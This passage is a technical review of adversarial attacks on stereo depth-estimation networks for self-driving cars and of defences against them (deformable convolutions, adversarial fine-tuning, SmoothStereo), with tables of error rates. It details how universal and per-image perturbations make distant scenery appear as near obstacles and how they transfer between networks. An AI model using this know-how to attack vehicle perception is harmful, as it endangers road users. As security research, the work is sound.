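Berger and colleagues therefore optimised a tile of 64 by 64 pixels for each camera and repeated it across the whole image. They had shrunk the images to 256 by 640 pixels, so 40 copies cover each one. The gradient for the tile is the average over all its copies:

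$$\bar g_I = \frac{h\,w}{H\,W}\sum_{i,j} g_I(i,j)$$

Here h and w are the height and width of the tile, H and W are those of the image, and $g_I(i,j)$ is the part of the image's gradient that falls under the copy at position (i, j). The same few values must raise the error over asphalt, hedges and sky.

Any tiled pattern is also a possible full-size pattern, so tiling only takes options away from the attacker. What it offers in return is better performance on unfamiliar scenes. To measure this, Berger and colleagues took patterns optimised on KITTI for AANet and added them to FlyingThings3D, the test part of Scene Flow, which shows computer-generated objects floating at random. These are the D1 errors at a budget of 0.02 for networks trained only on Scene Flow:

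| Size of the pattern | AANet | DeepPruner | PSMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 tile | 46.14% | 34.87% | 31.93% |
| 128 × 128 tile | 40.84% | 27.89% | 29.33% |
| Full image, 256 × 640 | 36.09% | 23.28% | 25.35% |

On KITTI itself, the 128-pixel tile did slightly more damage than the 64-pixel one. The 16- and 32-pixel tiles did the least, probably because they contain too few values.

This design was new only for stereo, though Berger and colleagues describe it as their main methodological innovation. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, had already repeated a tile and averaged the gradient over its copies, for the same reason. They attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. One pattern, with changes of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 (about 0.04), hid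 92% of the pedestrian pixels in scenes it had not been optimised on.

### Damage to known and unknown networks

Berger and colleagues tested their patterns on the same number of held-out KITTI 2015 pairs as Wong and colleagues, 40. The last column of the table shows what happens when the attacker has access only to AANet:

| D1 error on KITTI 2015 | Clean images | Own pattern, ε = 0.005 | Own pattern, ε = 0.02 | AANet's pattern, ε = 0.02 |
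|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.47% | 7.62% | 48.43% | 48.43% |
| DeepPruner | 1.28% | 8.90% | 52.74% | 52.66% |
| PSMNet | 4.25% | 28.97% | 87.72% | 61.66% |

A universal pattern needs a larger perturbation budget than one made for a single stereo pair. At a budget of 0.002, the universal pattern had a negligible effect, whereas Wong and colleagues' one-step attack raised PSMNet's error to 38%. At 0.02, the universal pattern caused more error than the one-step attack on AANet (48% against 42%) and somewhat less on the other two networks. The 40-step attack was still far stronger on all three.

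The patterns transferred between networks much better than the iterated per-image attack did. AANet's pattern harmed DeepPruner as much as DeepPruner's own pattern did. An attacker who knew nothing about the target could have downloaded AANet, computed a pattern on it, and caused DeepPruner to get more than half of its measured pixels wrong. The patterns probably transfer better because a pattern computed over 47,000 scenes can't depend much on peculiarities of one network's response to one image.

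On FlyingThings3D, patterns optimised on KITTI raised the average disparity error from about 1.3 pixels to 9.47 for AANet, 14.77 for DeepPruner and 18.88 for PSMNet. These networks had been trained only on Scene Flow, so their weights differed from the ones used to make the patterns. The two sets of weights are closely related, however, because networks for KITTI usually start from weights trained on Scene Flow. The errors were smaller when the network design differed as well. The pattern made for AANet raised the error to 6.86 pixels for PSMNet and 6.60 for DeepPruner, and the pattern made for DeepPruner raised it to only 4.49 for AANet.

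These results come from three networks published between 2018 and 2020. Liu and colleagues later tested more stereo networks, requiring each patch to appear at corresponding places in both images, and found that pixel-optimised attacks transfer poorly.

### Which parts of the scene go wrong, and in which direction

The most common disparity estimate on clean images is about 2 pixels. The pattern made for AANet raises it to about 50 pixels for all three networks. Focal length times baseline is about 201 at the reduced image width, instead of 389, so the corresponding depth falls from roughly 100 m to 4 m. PSMNet has another peak at about 110 pixels, or 1.8 m. The patterns made for DeepPruner and PSMNet produce peaks near 40 and 60 pixels, or 5 m and 3.4 m. A car relying on these estimates would treat the distant background as an obstacle just ahead.

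Berger and colleagues suspect that the training data causes this bias towards near distances, but leave the analysis to later work. The range of possible disparities may be enough to explain it. Most of a road scene is far away and so has a small disparity. If the true disparity is 2 pixels, an attacker can cause at most 2 pixels of error by lowering the estimate, but well over 100 by raising it. The repetition of the tile may also matter, though nobody has tested this. PSMNet's two peaks are about 60 pixels apart, close to the tile's width of 64, as one would expect if the networks were matching the repeated pattern across the two images. A fence produces false matches in the same way.

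Berger and colleagues used a segmentation network to label the KITTI images and computed the error for each type of object. When they attacked AANet with its own pattern, the D1 error was highest for sky (72.96%) and vegetation (58.52%) and lowest for trucks (14.19%) and cars (16.82%). Across all the networks and patterns, buildings, vegetation, sky and road were the most vulnerable, and cars, people, poles and traffic signs were the least.

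They attribute the difference to texture, since in blank regions the network relies on what it learned in training. The weights that store this knowledge operate on features that the perturbation has corrupted. The explanation works well for sky and road. Vegetation has plenty of texture, but its patches look alike, which also makes matching ambiguous. The figure for sky is weak evidence because lidar measures almost none of it.

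The attack is therefore least effective on the objects a car most needs to avoid. But an error of 17% on cars is still many times the network's usual error, and a false obstacle on the road surface can also cause an accident.

### Changed features and lost agreement

A budget of 0.02 barely alters the images, yet the estimates move by tens of pixels. Berger and colleagues looked for the point where the disturbance grows by comparing feature maps layer by layer. If $F_l$ is the output of layer l of the feature extractor, x an image and $\hat x$ the same image with the pattern added, they first computed the correlation at each location u between

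$$F_l(x)(u) \quad\text{and}\quad F_l(\hat x)(u)$$

A value of 1 means that the pattern causes no change measurable by correlation. For AANet, the value falls from about 1 to 0.76 through the layers, and the other two networks show the same trend. The feature extractor therefore amplifies the disturbance.

A change of this kind isn't enough to explain a stereo network's errors, although it could fully explain an image classifier's, since it may move the features across the boundary between "dog" and "cat". A stereo network matches each place in the left image to the place in the right image that resembles it, and if the pattern changed the features of both places in the same way, they would still match. For example, if it made every feature look a little more like foliage, the correlation with the clean features would fall, but the disparities could stay correct.

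Berger and colleagues therefore made a second measurement, which compares the left image with the right. They used the true disparity y(u) to find corresponding points and computed the correlation between

$$F_l(\hat x_L)(u) \quad\text{and}\quad F_l(\hat x_R)\big(u - y(u)\big)$$

On clean images, the features of the left and right images stay well correlated through all the layers. With the adversarial patterns added, their correlation falls further below the clean level in deeper layers. Points that look nearly the same in the two images end up with different features, so the correct match loses its advantage over the wrong ones. An attacker can also target this correlation directly instead of the disparity error.

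The measurement shows that the loss of agreement accompanies the wrong disparities, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. A network that compares features directly only needs the true match to score higher than the alternatives, so if the correlation falls for all of them together, the result may not change. Berger and colleagues measured the correlation only at the true match.

They developed a defence after noticing that AANet's correlation curve rises again between layers 20 and 30, which use deformable convolutions.

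### Deformable convolutions and explicit matching

An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution computes each output from nine fixed places, the location itself and its eight neighbours. Dai, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Deformable Convolutional Networks*, let the network move these nine places. With w for the filter's weights, $p_n$ for the fixed grid positions and $\Delta p_n$ for the shifts, the output at location $p_0$ is

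$$y(p_0) = \sum_{n} w(p_n)\; x(p_0 + p_n + \Delta p_n)$$

where x is now the input feature map. A second, ordinary convolution computes the shifts from that same feature map, so they differ from place to place and from image to image. A shift can be a fraction of a pixel, in which case the network interpolates between neighbouring values.

*AANet* (Xu and Zhang, 2020) adopted deformable convolutions to keep depth edges sharp. At the edge of a lamp post, a fixed filter mixes matching costs from the post with those from the wall behind it, and the post comes out too wide. With movable sampling points, the network can use costs from the post alone. AANet also learns how much weight to give each sampled point. It uses deformable convolutions both in cost aggregation and in its feature extractor, where Berger and colleagues saw the correlation recover.

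They suggest that the movable points let the network "avoid" the perturbation, just as the points avoid the far side of an edge. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the tiles cover the entire image, leaving no clean place to move to, and the network computes the shifts from features that the pattern has already disturbed. It is more plausible that the filter gathers points that resemble each other and so gives less influence to those that the pattern has changed most.

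They argue that explicit matching helps because comparing features for similarity ties the output to actual correspondences, whereas PSMNet's stacked features pass the disturbance on to later layers. This argument is also in some tension with their own measurements, since they say that the loss of agreement makes explicit matching find wrong correspondences. The experiments are better evidence than either explanation.

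Berger and colleagues trained versions of PSMNet and DeepPruner with 25 deformable convolutions in the feature extractor. They then computed a new universal pattern for each version, so these are adaptive attacks. DeepPruner is nearly PSMNet plus explicit matching, which gives a comparison of all four combinations at a budget of 0.02:

| D1 error on KITTI 2015 | Ordinary convolutions | 25 deformable convolutions |
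|---|---|---|
| Without explicit matching (PSMNet) | 87.72% | 52.10% |
| With explicit matching (DeepPruner) | 52.74% | 39.47% |

Either change alone lowers the error by about 35 percentage points, and both together lower it by 48. PSMNet with only 6 deformable convolutions had an error of 66.10%, so using more of them lowered the error further. Removing them from AANet raised its error from 48.43% to 54.32%. Berger and colleagues report that adding deformable convolutions to PSMNet did not reduce its accuracy on clean images.

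The drop from 87.72% to 39.47% is a 55% reduction. The paper's abstract gives "up to 60.5%", which does not match the figures at this budget.

Training may account for part of the improvement. The original PSMNet and DeepPruner were the released versions, while Berger and colleagues trained the modified ones themselves, and they trained DeepPruner for longer and on more KITTI data than PSMNet. Retraining an unmodified PSMNet would have shown how much the training contributed. Training alone probably doesn't explain an effect of 35 points, but it could explain AANet's 6 points.

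They present the design changes as an easy alternative to fine-tuning on attacked images, since the changes take only a few lines of code. That is fair for a network that someone is going to train anyway. For an existing network, fine-tuning was faster by their own timings. It took 9 to 11 hours on four graphics cards, while training each modified network took about four days on the same cards. Computing the patterns for fine-tuning adds as much as 12 hours on a single card for each budget.

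Fine-tuning also gave lower errors. In the next table, every figure again comes from a new pattern computed against the network in question:

| D1 error at ε = 0.02 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 87.72% | 35.75% |
| DeepPruner | 52.74% | 31.54% |
| DeepPruner with 25 deformable convolutions | 39.47% | 33.85% |
| AANet | 48.43% | 25.54% |

Berger and colleagues found that the fine-tuned PSMNet and the redesigned one were comparable at smaller budgets. They recommend combining the two defences, which gave 33.85%, the lowest figure among their PSMNet variants. But the ordinary DeepPruner reached 31.54% after fine-tuning, so the deformable convolutions did not help a network that already had explicit matching and adversarial training. The two defences seem to address much the same weakness.

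Fine-tuning also gave some protection against patterns made for other networks. The original pattern made for AANet caused errors of 52.66% in DeepPruner and 61.66% in PSMNet. Fine-tuning each network on patterns made for it reduced these errors to 11.32% and 31.54%. The design changes also helped when the attacker could use only DeepPruner to make the pattern. In that test, PSMNet with 25 deformable convolutions was about as robust as AANet, and adding explicit matching made it the most robust of all.

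None of these defences comes close to restoring normal accuracy. The redesigned network still gets about 40% of measured pixels wrong, and the best fine-tuned network about 25%, compared with 1–2% on clean images. A universal pattern is also a fairly weak attack. Wong and colleagues' 40-step attack gave AANet an error of about 87%, even though AANet has both deformable convolutions and explicit matching. Berger and colleagues do not report testing their redesigned networks against attacks of that kind.

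The design's effect on ordinary image faults, which every car encounters, may be a stronger reason to adopt it. Berger and colleagues tested JPEG compression, several kinds of blur, and shot noise (the grain in photographs taken in poor light). By their measure, the changes made PSMNet 70% more robust to these faults on average. A moderate blur had raised DeepPruner's error by as much as 131%, and deformable convolutions made it 60% more robust on average.

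Wong and Soatto have since worked on a defence that needs no training, described in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It shifts the image by a few pixels in various directions, computes the features each time, shifts them back into place and averages them. The scene's features line up and survive the averaging, while the effects of the perturbation differ from shift to shift and partly cancel. In the paper's stereo tests, this recovered up to 71.9% of the accuracy lost to attacks, but it requires running the feature extractor many times.

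### A filter on the lens

Berger and colleagues write that an attacker could turn their patterns into a filter and place it over a camera lens. This attack requires a different pattern in each of the two images. A printed object looks the same to both cameras, but a separate filter on each lens could provide those different patterns.

Putting the perturbation on the lens is very unlikely to work, because the camera focuses on the road and anything on the lens is far out of focus. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small dots on transparent film and put the film over a lens. A dot with a radius of 0.6 mm became a blurred, see-through spot with a radius of about 40 pixels, in images about 224 pixels wide. Below a certain size, smaller dots made the spot fainter but no smaller. One such spot covers over a third of the image's width, whereas a 64-pixel tile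 covers a tenth and contains fine detail. The exact sizes depend on the camera, but *AdvRain* (2023), a study of imitation raindrops on lenses, describes the same restriction to blurry patterns. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) calls attaching pixel-level perturbations to a lens impossible.

A filter also changes the image in a different way. Berger and colleagues add the same amount to a pixel whatever the scene behind it. A translucent mark blends its own colour with the scene, and both Li and colleagues and Zolfi and colleagues model the result as

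$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,c$$

where x is the original brightness, c the brightness of the mark and a its opacity. The change is a(c − x), which depends on x. A mid-grey mark with an opacity of 4% would darken a white wall by 0.02, brighten a black tyre by 0.02 and leave mid-grey asphalt as it was. The pattern would reverse its sign from one object to the next, and an attack computed for a fixed pattern would have no reason to survive that.

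Coarse patterns on a lens can still fool other kinds of network. Li and colleagues' six-dot stickers made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label in about half of the video frames. Zolfi and colleagues used eight blurry ovals to hide 42.27% of stop signs from an object detector, compared with 20.57% for randomly placed ovals, though they filmed a computer screen with a webcam. Neither study involved stereo. The effect of coarse blended spots on disparity can't be reliably predicted from the results for fine noise, so someone would have to optimise the spots for two cameras from the start and test them.

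An attacker would also need access to the cameras to fit such a filter, perhaps through the supply chain, as Zolfi and colleagues suggest. The realistic way to use Berger and colleagues' patterns is still to break into the car's software and add them to the image data, which can now be done fast enough for live video. Berger and colleagues, like Wong and colleagues earlier, expect a car's other sensors to prevent harm. That expectation is reasonable for a car with lidar, but less so if the car's makers chose stereo cameras to avoid using lidar.

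## An attack that drives left and right features apart

The attacks described so far target the disparity map, the stereo network's final output. Berger and colleagues found that corresponding points no longer had similar features, but this was a side effect of the attack. The left-right discrepancy attack, published in January 2024, pursues this effect directly. It computes noise to make the left and right feature maps differ and, like earlier attacks, to increase the disparity error. As in Wong and colleagues' attacks, the attacker computes the noise separately for each image pair, with different noise for the left and right images.

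### Comparing two feature maps

Like Berger and colleagues, the designers compare features at corresponding points. They first warp the right map, moving each feature sideways by the disparity so that it lands on its partner. If $F_{L,i}$ is the left feature map at layer i and $\tilde F_{R,i}$ is the warped right one, they measure the similarity at location u as

$$S_i(u) = \frac{F_{L,i}(u)}{\|F_{L,i}(u)\|} \cdot \frac{\tilde F_{R,i}(u)}{\|\tilde F_{R,i}(u)\|}$$

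Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack adjusts the pixels to raise a "warping loss", which grows as the left map and the warped right map become less similar. This loss was tested on three layers of the feature extractor, from shallow to deep, one layer at a time.

Liu and colleagues later rebuilt the attack for printed patches and wrote its objective out in full. They minimise

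$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u \in \Omega} \cos\big(F_L(u),\; F_R(u - d_s(u))\big)$$

where Ω is the area of the patch and $d_s$ is the disparity scaled down to the size of the feature map. In a map a quarter as wide as the image, a disparity of 20 pixels becomes a shift of 5. (Their printed formula shifts the left map, and in the wrong direction. This must be a slip, since their rule for placing the patch in the two images has the geometry right.)

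One plausible reason that attacking the features works better than attacking the output directly is the softmax function at the end of many networks. When nearly all the probability is on one disparity, the gradient for distant candidates is close to zero, so a step that raises the disparity error mostly moves the estimate to a neighbouring value. Feature similarity has no such flat region. However, reducing the similarity of the true match does not guarantee a wrong estimate, because that match may still score higher than every alternative. This is a good reason to combine the feature loss with the output loss.

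### What the percentages measure

The designers attacked AANet, DeepPruner and CREStereo, a 2022 network that refines its estimate repeatedly, as RAFT-Stereo does. They compared their combined loss with a "vanilla" attack that uses only the disparity loss and is essentially the attack of Wong and colleagues. The vanilla attack's one-step D1 errors, 34% for AANet and 57% for DeepPruner, are fairly close to the 42% and 60% that Wong and colleagues measured at a budget of 0.02. Each cell in the table gives the result for the disparity loss alone, then for the combined loss. Mean error is the same as EPE.

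| Network and attack | KITTI 2015, mean error (pixels) | KITTI 2015, D1 error | Scene Flow, mean error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet, one step | 2.91 → 21.51 | 34.36% → 65.41% | 5.88 → 9.55 |
| AANet, iterated | 48.36 → 163.69 | 82.77% → 99.47% | 51.52 → 138.39 |
| DeepPruner, one step | 4.59 → 5.89 | 56.76% → 51.62% | 13.88 → 14.23 |
| DeepPruner, iterated | 179.13 → 179.34 | 100% → 100% | 170.71 → 170.73 |
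| CREStereo, one step | 1.66 → 1.70 | 7.80% → 14.33% | 2.10 → 2.30 |
| CREStereo, iterated | 26.43 → 84.36 | 82.77% → 93.68% | 46.65 → 86.16 |

Without an attack, the mean error on KITTI was between 0.42 and 0.61 pixels for all three networks.

The headline claim is that the attack outperforms existing ones by 219% on KITTI and 85% on Scene Flow, measured by mean error. Both figures match the last row of the table, which covers one network, CREStereo, under the iterated attack. They are relative to the error the vanilla attack caused (on KITTI, 84.36 is 219% more than 26.43). The gains are larger for AANet, at 238% and 169%, but only about 0.1% and 0.01% for DeepPruner.

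The new loss shows no gain on DeepPruner because the vanilla attack's average error was already 179 pixels, which means that almost every estimate was at the near limit of the network's range. The one-step attack on DeepPruner is less favourable to the method. The mean error rose a little, but the share of wrong pixels fell from 56.76% to 51.62%, so the new loss made fewer pixels wrong, with larger errors on average.

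The percentage increase in disparity error also overstates the increase in distance error. A car 20 m ahead has a disparity of 19.5 pixels at KITTI's original image width. If the network overestimates this by CREStereo's vanilla average of 26 pixels, the car appears at 8.5 m. With the combined loss and an error of 84 pixels, it appears at 3.7 m. The disparity error more than triples, while the distance error grows from 11.5 m to 16.3 m. Either error would make the attacked car brake hard unnecessarily. Once an attack has made the whole scene appear within a few metres, further disparity error changes the estimated distance very little.

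The D1 column is therefore a better guide to what the new loss adds. The gain there is substantial for AANet in both versions and moderate for CREStereo. (AANet and CREStereo have exactly the same vanilla D1 error, 82.77%, with very different mean errors. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.)

CREStereo's results are also relevant to newer networks, many of which use the same repeated refinement. On KITTI, the iterated attack made its estimates wrong at more than 90% of pixels, while a one-step attack with either loss made no more than 15% wrong. The one-step results alone could be mistaken for real robustness.

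### A classifier as a stand-in

In the black-box version, the attacker computes the noise with ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, and needs neither the target network nor any other stereo network to do so. ResNet-18 processes the left image and then the right one, and the attacker computes noise that drives the two sets of features apart. The noisy images then go to the stereo network. ResNet-18 was not trained to match images, but its early layers detect edges and textures much as a stereo network's do.

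The attacker also needs disparities to warp the right features, and can get them from a source such as lidar or an older matching program. This is a small obstacle for someone who already controls both image streams.

The designers give these results as increases over the error on clean images, whereas the 219% uses a different baseline. AANet's D1 error on KITTI rose by 507%, but only to about 6.7%, because it started at 1.11%. The same calculation puts DeepPruner's error at 6.8% and CREStereo's at 5.2%. The attack using the stand-in added about a tenth as much error as the one-step attack on the networks themselves for AANet and DeepPruner, and about a fifth as much for CREStereo.

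The attack lost less of its effect on Scene Flow, where it raised DeepPruner's D1 error to about 60%, compared with 74% for the one-step attack with full access. DeepPruner already got almost 20% of pixels wrong without any attack. AANet's error reached 20% and CREStereo's 6.6%.

An attacker would usually do better to compute the noise on a real stereo network than on a classifier. Several stereo networks are free to download, and noise computed on AANet did far more damage to DeepPruner than the classifier's noise did. The classifier is more useful for studying the features. Noise that separates its left and right features also disturbs stereo matching, so part of the weakness lies in filters that many vision networks share.

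The designers also repeated the attack with a random half of the classifier's feature channels. This did about as much damage as using all of them, and slightly more to AANet and DeepPruner on KITTI when the features came from the shallowest layer. The designers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that many filters in a layer respond to much the same thing. They suggest that removing some of these filters might make a network both smaller and more robust, but they did not test this.

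### Are the shallow layers the weak point?

The attack worked best on the shallowest layer. These are the D1 errors on KITTI for each choice of layer:

| Layer attacked | AANet | DeepPruner | CREStereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 27.95% | 29.34% | 18.45% |
| Middle | 26.70% | 16.30% | 12.56% |
| Deepest | 22.98% | 21.34% | 6.04% |

For AANet and DeepPruner, these errors are well below the combined results, so they apparently come from the warping loss alone in a single step. They are also below those from the disparity loss alone. For CREStereo, the warping loss causes a larger error by itself (18.45%) than in combination (14.33%). How much the new loss helps the attack evidently depends a good deal on the network.

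Noise computed on the shallowest layer gave the highest D1 error for all three networks on both datasets, though for AANet the middle layer gave a higher mean error. The trend was steeper with the stand-in, ResNet-18, where noise from the shallowest layer raised AANet's D1 error by 507% and noise from the three deeper layers raised it by 348%, 269% and 193%.

The designers' explanation is that a disagreement introduced early propagates through all later layers. Their similarity measurements partly support this, since attacking the shallowest layer lowered the average similarity across all layers more than attacking deeper ones did. Across networks, however, a larger loss of similarity didn't mean larger disparity errors. CREStereo lost the most similarity (29%) but had the smallest disparity errors of the three networks, while AANet lost only 10% and had errors of almost 28%.

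The trend has other possible explanations. The straight-line approximation behind a one-step attack is more accurate after two or three layers than after twenty, so the shallowest layer may just be the easiest to attack in one step. Comparing the layers with an iterated attack would help to settle this. The results for the stand-in are even weaker evidence about stereo networks in particular. Early filters are more alike across networks than the specialised later ones, so noise aimed at early filters would transfer better whether or not stereo matching depended on them most.

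### The same objective on a printed patch

Liu and colleagues tested the attack under harder conditions on nine networks. Their patch had to look the same to both cameras and work across many scenes. This removes most of what the original attack relies on, because the two views of the patch start out alike and the networks' shared layers turn similar inputs into similar features. Differences between the left and right features can come only from less direct sources, such as the different backgrounds around the patch in each view.

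Feature attacks on a network with known weights still worked under these conditions. A patch of 150 by 300 pixels computed on PSMNet's features made PSMNet estimate the wrong disparity over about 70% of the patch. The same patch caused errors of 39% to 51% in three other networks, but less than 20% in the remaining five, including 0.9% in RAFT-Stereo. Of the 72 pairings of a source network with a different target, 61 had an error below 10%. Attacks on later stages of the network transferred even worse. Two standard ways to improve transfer, momentum and attacking several networks at once, did not help much. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original study was too optimistic about transfer.

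They also found that attacks on later stages usually did more damage when the attacker had the network's weights. They suggest that the later parts of a network clean up disturbances introduced early on, which is nearly the reverse of the propagation argument. An early disturbance clearly doesn't always grow, but the two findings can both be true, because one compares layers within the feature extractor, using separate noise for each image, and the other compares the extractor with the stages after it, using a shared print.

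### Where a defence should act

The paper does not test a defence. It presents the sensitivity of shallow layers as a guide for later work, which suggests that protection should start with those layers.

The test-time defence of Lao and colleagues, which averages features over slightly shifted copies of the image, offers some support. On an image classifier, averaging after only the first block of layers gave strong robustness, and averaging after the second gave the best results. Their measurements on another classifier suggest that early averaging works because the attack's effects on different copies are less correlated there, so more of the disturbance cancels. The average correlation was 0.09 at the first layer and as high as 0.41 deeper in. With 25 copies and equally large disturbances, about 36% of the disturbance would remain after averaging at the first layer, and about 66% at the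 deeper one.

The 71.9% recovery that Lao and colleagues report for stereo is a fall in PSMNet's mean error from 64 to 18 pixels, at a budget of 0.005. The benefit was smaller when measured by D1 error, which fell only from 85% to 71%. Randomised smoothing, an older method that averages over copies with random noise added, did better at that budget, with a mean error of 11 pixels and a D1 error of 70%. The attacks in these tests targeted the disparity error, so Lao and colleagues' defence has not been tested against noise aimed at the features it averages.

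Protecting only the first layers would leave deeper layers open to attack. Attacking DeepPruner's deepest layer instead of its shallowest still made 21% of its pixels wrong. A defence also does not have to act at the very start, since AANet's left-right correlation recovered much deeper in the network.

Adversarial training against attacks on feature matching has gone badly so far. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on patches computed against the feature-matching stage, with 20 gradient steps per patch. PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo stopped producing usable disparities, even at a tenth of the original learning rate. The third network, Mocha, stayed accurate on clean images but still failed on repetitive patterns that they had found by search instead of by gradients. Cheng and colleagues had trained PSMNet successfully on image-wide noise, so the collapse may be partly due to the large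 patches or to training on one image pair at a time. It is also still unclear whether an extractor can learn to give corresponding points matching features under attack when trained explicitly to do so.

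## Training features to stay consistent under attack

A stereo network normally learns only from errors in its final disparities, so nothing in training requires corresponding points in the left and right images to have similar features. An attack can exploit this by driving those features apart. Two training methods constrain the features directly. SmoothStereo, a defence from 2020, penalises changes in the features of attacked images. A training loss from 2022 pulls the features of corresponding points together, but it was designed for unfamiliar scenes and did not use attacked images.

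In *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Rao and colleagues (2020) designed SmoothStereo as an addition to adversarial training. They objected that plain adversarial training ignores how the two images of a stereo pair constrain each other. In a journal article with the same title, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) added SmoothStereoV2, which also replaces some of the network's basic functions with smoother ones.

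### Penalising a change in the left-right distance

SmoothStereo treats a network as two parts. The "sibling branches" process the left and right images separately and produce $F_L(x_L)$ and $F_R(x_R)$. A later part combines them into fused features $G(x_L, x_R)$, from which the network computes its output. The distance between the siblings' results is

$$D(x_L, x_R) = \| F_L(x_L) - F_R(x_R) \|_1$$

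where the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. This distance is not supposed to be zero. It depends on how far away an object is and which way it faces, and Sun and colleagues use it as a cheap substitute for measuring those things directly. An attack doesn't move the object, so they want D to stay where it was. With $v_L$ and $v_R$ for the perturbations, the penalty is

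$$R_{pair} = \big| D(x_L + v_L,\, x_R + v_R) - D(x_L, x_R) \big|$$

The idea is easiest to justify for object detection, its original application, where the siblings' results include a box around each car in each image. If the left edge of a car's box is at column 600 in the left image and column 580 in the right, the car's disparity is 20 pixels. An attack that changes this disparity changes the car's apparent distance.

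Sun and colleagues worried that training might satisfy the penalty in a useless way, by making the two branches produce identical results, so they added a margin m inside the distance. The distance becomes $\| F_L(x_L) - F_R(x_R) + m \|_1$, with the same m for the clean and the attacked pair. It is hard to see how this helps, because if a network gives every image the same features, D equals the size of m before and after the attack, and the penalty is still zero. The ordinary training loss prevents such a collapse, because a network with constant features can't find any cars.

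The margin does have one useful effect that the paper doesn't mention, which is to penalise attacks that swap the left and right features. Suppose a left feature of 5 and a right feature of 3 trade places under attack. Without a margin, the distance is 2 both before and after the attack, so the penalty is zero. With a margin of 1, the distance falls from 3 to 1, so the penalty is 2.

A second penalty covers the fused features, which should simply stay the same:

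$$R_{fused} = \| G(x_L + v_L,\, x_R + v_R) - G(x_L, x_R) \|_1$$

It needs no margin, since the comparison is between the same features before and after the attack.

### How the left-right link drops out

The first penalty contains absolute values inside absolute values, which are awkward to optimise, and someone has to choose m. Sun and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Let $\Delta F_L$ be the change that the attack causes in the left features and $\Delta F_R$ the change in the right ones. Two applications of the triangle inequality give

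$$R_{pair} \;\le\; \| \Delta F_L - \Delta F_R \|_1 \;\le\; \| \Delta F_L \|_1 + \| \Delta F_R \|_1$$

The first step uses the fact that the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the length of the vector between them. The margin cancels here. The second step uses the fact that the length of a difference is at most the sum of the two lengths. (The appendices to both papers misprint the first inequality with a plus sign in place of a minus, but the lines that follow are right.)

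The bound is correct, but it no longer compares the left feature with the right. Suppose the left feature is 5 and the right feature is 3, and an attack raises them to 9 and 7. The distance between them stays at 2, so the original penalty is 0, but the bound adds the change in each feature and gives 4 + 4 = 8. Training on the bound therefore penalizes the network for a change that the original penalty was meant to allow.

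If both boxes shifted 4 pixels in the same direction, the car would appear slightly to one side but at the same distance. Similarly, two corresponding points still match if their features change in the same way.

The second step alone removes the link. The middle expression, $\| \Delta F_L - \Delta F_R \|_1$, already has no margin or nested absolute values, and in the example it equals |4 − 4| = 0. Stopping there would have kept the stereo constraint. Sun and colleagues do not explain why they went further, though separate terms are easier to expand in the way the next step requires.

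The final bound is still reasonable to minimise, because if neither image's features change, their relation can't change either. But it is a general penalty on unstable features, and deleting one term would make it usable for a single-camera network. The 2022 article nevertheless says that the regularisation terms help the network learn the relationships between the left and right images. After the relaxation, only the term for the fused features involves both images, and it too only penalises instability.

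The bound also happens to remove a problem with the original distance D, which subtracts the right features from the left ones entry by entry. For whole feature maps, this compares equal positions rather than corresponding points. In a feature map at a quarter of the image's width, a car 20 m ahead is shifted by about 5 cells, so the subtraction may pair the car's rear light with the road beside it. The attack in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by shifting the right features by the disparity before comparing them. SmoothStereo's final bound compares each feature map only with its own clean version, so equal positions are the right ones to compare.

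### A linear part and a remainder

Sun and colleagues next split each change into the part that the gradient predicts and whatever is left over. For the left image,

$$\| \Delta F_L \|_1 \;\le\; \| v_L \nabla F_L(x_L) \|_1 + h_L, \qquad h_L = \| F_L(x_L + v_L) - F_L(x_L) - v_L \nabla F_L(x_L) \|_1$$

The first term on the right is how much the features would change if they responded linearly to the perturbation. The remainder $h_L$ is the size of the gap between this linear prediction and the actual change. Suppose the left feature rises from 5 to 9, a change of 4. If the gradient predicts a rise of 3, the two terms are 3 and 1, and the bound equals the true change. If the gradient predicts a rise of 6, the terms are 6 and 2, and the bound is 8, twice the true change.

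The same split applies to the right features and the fused ones. Adding the three straight-line terms gives $L_\nabla$, and adding the three remainders gives $L_h$. With $L_o$ for the network's ordinary loss, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L_o + L_\nabla + \max_{v_L, v_R} L_h \,\Big]$$

with both perturbations limited to the budget ε. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of image pairs and add random noise within the budget.
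2. Compute $L_h$ and adjust the noise to raise it, repeating this a set number of times.
3. With the resulting noise, compute all three terms and adjust the network's weights to lower their sum.

The random start matters because the remainder and its gradient are both zero when there is no perturbation.

The reason for targeting the remainder comes from earlier defences for classifiers. If a network's response is strongly curved, gradients at one point are a poor guide to its response a short distance away. A network can also learn to produce misleading gradients without becoming any safer, which researchers call gradient obfuscation. Straightening the response makes the attacks used in training more informative. The earlier defences straightened the loss, whereas SmoothStereo's remainders measure the curvature of the features. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as smoothing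 the loss surface.

The training objective doesn't bound the worst change an attacker could cause, because it searches for perturbations using curvature alone. If a feature responds steeply but linearly, its remainder is zero for every perturbation, so it doesn't affect which perturbation the search chooses. $L_\nabla$ penalises steep responses, but only for the chosen perturbation, which may not be the one that moves the features most. This may not be a serious problem in practice, since the results for AANet suggest that curvature predicts damage well.

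### Smoother activation functions

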